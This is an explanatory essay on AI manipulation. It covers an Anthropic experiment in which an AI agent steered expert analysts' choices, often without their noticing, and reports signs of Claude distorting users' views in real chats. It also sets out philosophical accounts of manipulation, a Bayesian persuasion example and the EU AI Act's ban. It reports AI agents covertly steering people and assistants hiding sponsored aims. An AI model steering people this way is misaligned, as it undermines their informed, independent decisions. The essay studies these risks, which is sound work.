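On the four analytical decisions, people chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with 50% if it had no influence. They therefore chose a given option only about 14% of the time when the agent favoured the alternative, a difference of 72 percentage points. If nobody reacted against the agent, it determined the choice in 72% of these decisions. In the other 28%, people would have chosen the same option whichever one the agent favoured, and half of those choices matched the agent's favoured option by chance.

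| What the researchers measured | Effect of the agent's position | Could be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice on the four analytical decisions | +72 points | No |
| Switching after having taken a side | +53 points | No |
| Final recommendation | +17 points | Yes (p = 0.069) |
| Recommending a policy that conflicts with one's own estimate | +23 points | Yes (p = 0.110) |

The agent's arguments about method had a much larger effect than its arguments about the final recommendation, and they may also have mattered more in the end, because the choice of method affects what the data seem to show. In an exploratory analysis, the positions assigned to the agent predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The researchers could predict people because the agent had already steered them, which reverses the usual argument that people can be steered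 because they are predictable. A coin toss chose each position, so the agent's aims did not depend on a forecast of what the analyst would do.

When participants explained their choices in writing, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, adds that six participants guessed the study was about AI's influence on people, but none suspected a coin toss.

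Asking experts to explain their decisions is a poor way to find out how much an AI influenced them. Someone who finds an argument convincing will naturally give the argument as their reason, not whoever suggested it, so the analysts were not necessarily deceiving themselves.

The 86% also comes from decisions on which participants had little to lose by deferring. Both options were reasonable, the cooperative was invented, and the participants were experts in statistics rather than farming, as Wright points out. A farmer with money at stake might have argued more. The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 people had started, which leaves slightly more room for choices that favour a result, but that can't explain an effect of 72 points. The experiment is strong evidence that an agent can settle questions on which experts have no firm view, but much weaker evidence that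 it could get them to do something they have good reason to reject.

### Moving some people and moving one

Suppose a campaign raises the share of people who choose an option from 50% to 55%. If it turns nobody against the option, it changes the choice of one person in twenty. Among ten million people, 500,000 would choose differently, enough to turn a tied vote into a lead of one million.

The same campaign will probably make no difference to Ana. If she is typical, it raises her chance of choosing the option from 50% to 55%. Even if she does choose it, the chance that the campaign was the reason is only 5/55, or one in 11.

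Whether a weak influence is enough depends on how many people have to respond as intended or how many steps have to succeed. The figures below are based on the assumption that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others.

| What has to happen | Chance for each one | Chance overall |
|---|---|---|
| Ten steps all succeed | 90% | 35% |
| At least one of five tries succeeds | 20% | 67% |
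| At least one of 500 employees responds | 1% | 99% |
| Three named officials all agree | 20% | 0.8% |

A ten-step plan has a 90% chance of succeeding only if each step works about 99% of the time. Participants in Anthropic's experiment followed the agent on 86% of analytical decisions. If those decisions were independent, only about 55% of people would have followed it on all four.

Real attempts are often not independent. If one person in five always gives in and the others never do, five tries on the same person still succeed only 20% of the time. The same dependence makes a long plan more likely to succeed when every step has to work. If nine people in ten go along with everything, all ten steps succeed 90% of the time, compared with 35% if each step had an independent 90% chance. An average success rate therefore can't show how much persistence would help, and researchers would have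 to measure repeated attempts on the same people.

Many threats can succeed by working on only some people. A thief can enter a company's network with any employee's password, a fraudster can profit from the few people who reply, and a party in a close election can benefit from winning over any voters. Even rare effects can reach many people on a widely used service. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* describes an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. It found signs that the AI had distorted someone's view of reality in one in 1,300 conversations (about 1,150) and their actions in one in 6,000 (about 250). These figures measure signs of harm rather than attempts to steer people.

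Other threats depend on one particular person, such as the judge in a trial or the only engineer who can switch off a safety system. A method that works on one person in five will usually fail against that person, and a failed attempt may alert them. Organisations can make these attacks harder by requiring several people to agree. If each of two officials has a 20% chance of giving in and they decide independently, the chance that both do is 4%. But if both rely on the same AI agent for advice, the chance could be as high as 20%, and their agreement would be much less reassuring than it looked. Herdagdelen and colleagues raise the same concern about science, where many researchers who use one model could reach the same conclusion because of its bias.

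### Three accounts of manipulation

Steering someone is not always manipulating them. A doctor who explains why a patient should stop smoking, for example, also hopes to change what the patient does. Philosophers disagree about what makes steering manipulative.

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits a weakness in how a person decides. It differs from persuasion, which appeals openly to the person's power to decide, and from coercion, which takes away their acceptable options. Manipulation need not involve anything false. In one of their examples, the ride-hailing company Uber used its app to tell drivers who tried to stop work that they were, say, $10 away from earning $330. The sum could be correct, but the message exploited people's tendency to fix on a target, even an arbitrary one.

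Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, explains why it is attractive to define manipulation as hidden influence. If a person willingly goes along with an open influence, it is hard to say what is wrong with it, and if they go along unwillingly, it looks like coercion. Requiring manipulation to be hidden separates it from both cases.

But some manipulation seems to be completely open. In one case Klenk takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice plans a trip to New York, and her father keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. In another, from Moti Gorin, two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and one is a recovering alcoholic. The other drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness, without hiding that he wants her to relapse. She relapses, and he gets the promotion. A defender of the hidden-influence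 view could reply that neither woman saw exactly how the pressure was working on her, but by that standard nearly every emotional appeal would be hidden, including many that nobody would call manipulative.

Robert Noggle's 1996 account of manipulation does not require secrecy. He holds that someone acts manipulatively if they try to give another person what they themselves regard as a false belief, a desire stronger than that person's reasons justify, or an emotion that is out of proportion. The colleague who encourages a relapse clearly does this, because he is trying to create a craving that he knows she has every reason to resist.

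Janice's father is the difficult case for Noggle, because he sincerely thinks she ought to feel very guilty. He is correcting her feelings by his own standards, so on Noggle's account he isn't acting manipulatively. Noggle could judge the guilt by another standard, such as what Janice would accept on reflection, but then anyone who sincerely argued for a mistaken view would risk counting as a manipulator.

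Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator picks a method because it works and is indifferent to whether it helps the other person see reasons for what they are doing. This definition covers both open and hidden influence and doesn't require an intention to mislead. It may be too broad, though, because a recommender system that ranks titles only by predicted clicks does so without regard to anyone's reasons. Such a system could count as manipulative even when it puts the next episode at the top of the page for someone who was about to search for it. Critics of these systems may accept that result, but it would mean that manipulation is often harmless.

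The accounts also differ on the shopping assistants that promoted sponsored books. If manipulation is hidden influence, an assistant that hides its aim is manipulative. A clear "Sponsored" label weakens that charge, but an assistant that still chooses its arguments only because they sell remains careless in Klenk's sense. None of the three definitions requires the manipulator to predict anything, and Janice's father only had to keep talking until she gave in.

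### Does being rational protect people?

One traditional argument for consistent preferences is that inconsistent ones can cost money. Suppose Ana prefers a theatre ticket to a football ticket, a concert ticket to a theatre ticket, and a football ticket to a concert ticket. She will pay £1 to swap any ticket for one she prefers. If she starts with a football ticket, a trader can sell her three swaps in a row, after which she has a football ticket again and is £3 poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump. Lichtenstein used a version of it on the student who lost 149 points on each round of trades.

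Even though Ana's preferences form a cycle, the pump works only if the trader discovers the cycle and controls the offers, and Ana doesn't look ahead. In 1986 the philosopher Frederic Schick objected that someone who sees where the trades lead can refuse to pay without changing any of her preferences between tickets.

If Ana's preferences are consistent, she cannot be exploited by the money pump, but she is easier to predict. Anyone who learns that she prefers concerts to theatre and theatre to football can work out that she will choose a concert over football, even if she has never faced that choice. Ten options make 45 pairs, but about 22 well-chosen comparisons are enough to rank all ten and predict her choices between the remaining pairs.

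Being rational doesn't protect a person from all manipulation. If a shopping assistant leaves the best laptop off its list, she will choose the second best. If the assistant gives her false information about the battery, she may reason perfectly from a false belief. Even truthful evidence can steer a rational person if someone else decides which evidence to collect, as the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed in 2011.

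In their example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. With no further evidence, the judge acquits everyone. The prosecutor may choose any investigation but must report its result truthfully, and the judge knows how the investigation works. The prosecutor chooses a test that comes back positive for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones.

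| Out of 100 defendants | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result, judge convicts | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Negative result, judge acquits | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Half of those who test positive are guilty, which is just enough for a conviction. The prosecutor wins 60 of 100 cases, although only 30 of the defendants are guilty and the judge has made no mistake in reasoning. The judge's predictability helps the prosecutor, who can design the test precisely because the judge follows a known rule. If the threshold were uncertain, the prosecutor would have to be more cautious.

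The judge's rationality still limits the prosecutor, who could not push the conviction rate above 60% without the judge starting to ignore positive results. The judge is right about 70 defendants in 100 with or without the test, so the prosecutor has changed the verdicts without making the judge less accurate. In this example, being rational keeps the judge from ending up worse off by the judge's own standard, but it doesn't stop the prosecutor from steering the verdicts, and 30 innocent people go to prison as a result.

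### What the EU's ban requires

The European Union's AI Act bans some kinds of manipulation by AI. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* set out four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. A company or other organisation puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques, which people can't consciously notice, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
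3. The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
4. The result is significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it, to those people or to others.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm. Showing that a system predicts people well would not establish any of this.

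The third condition concerns an incremental effect, which nobody can observe for one person. The guidelines make this condition easier to meet by borrowing from consumer law. Authorities only have to prove that the system is likely to change people's behaviour, not that it has done so. They normally consider the effect on an average member of the group the system targets. If the manipulation is tailored to individuals, so that an average is of little use, they may instead examine its effect on specific people. Randomised experiments on groups could therefore be useful evidence.

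The ban can apply even if nobody intends the manipulation. Under the guidelines, it covers systems that learn manipulative techniques during training, but not incidental manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions. It can also cover cases where people notice an attempt to influence them but can't resist it, so in that respect the law is broader than the hidden-influence account.

In other respects, the guidelines call for a narrow reading of the ban because breaches carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is more. Ordinary persuasion stays legal. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a system may appeal to people's emotions if it is transparent and gives accurate information. The Forum describes the overall threshold for the ban as high and some of its elements as very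 subjective.

The requirement of significant harm probably excludes many effective systems. An assistant that hid its aim got more people to choose sponsored books. It might well meet the first three conditions, but ending up with a different free e-book is not significant harm. The same methods could be illegal if used to sell people ruinous investments. The guidelines give the example of a wellness chatbot that leads some users to exercise dangerously, without rest or water, even though its provider meant to keep them healthy.

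The ban is also poorly suited to influence that is weak but widespread. Under the guidelines, the scale of harm is relevant, but the effect on individuals must also be significant in each case. A system that tricked ten million people out of €1 each would take €10 million, yet it could be hard to show that it had significantly harmed any of them. Some of these cases may fall under consumer law, data protection law or the Digital Services Act, which forbids online platforms from designing deceptive or manipulative interfaces.

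The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act, along with new transparency rules, on 2 August 2026. A ban on AI systems that make non-consensual sexual images took effect on 2 December 2026, bringing the number of bans to nine. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a national authority, which can also investigate without a complaint.
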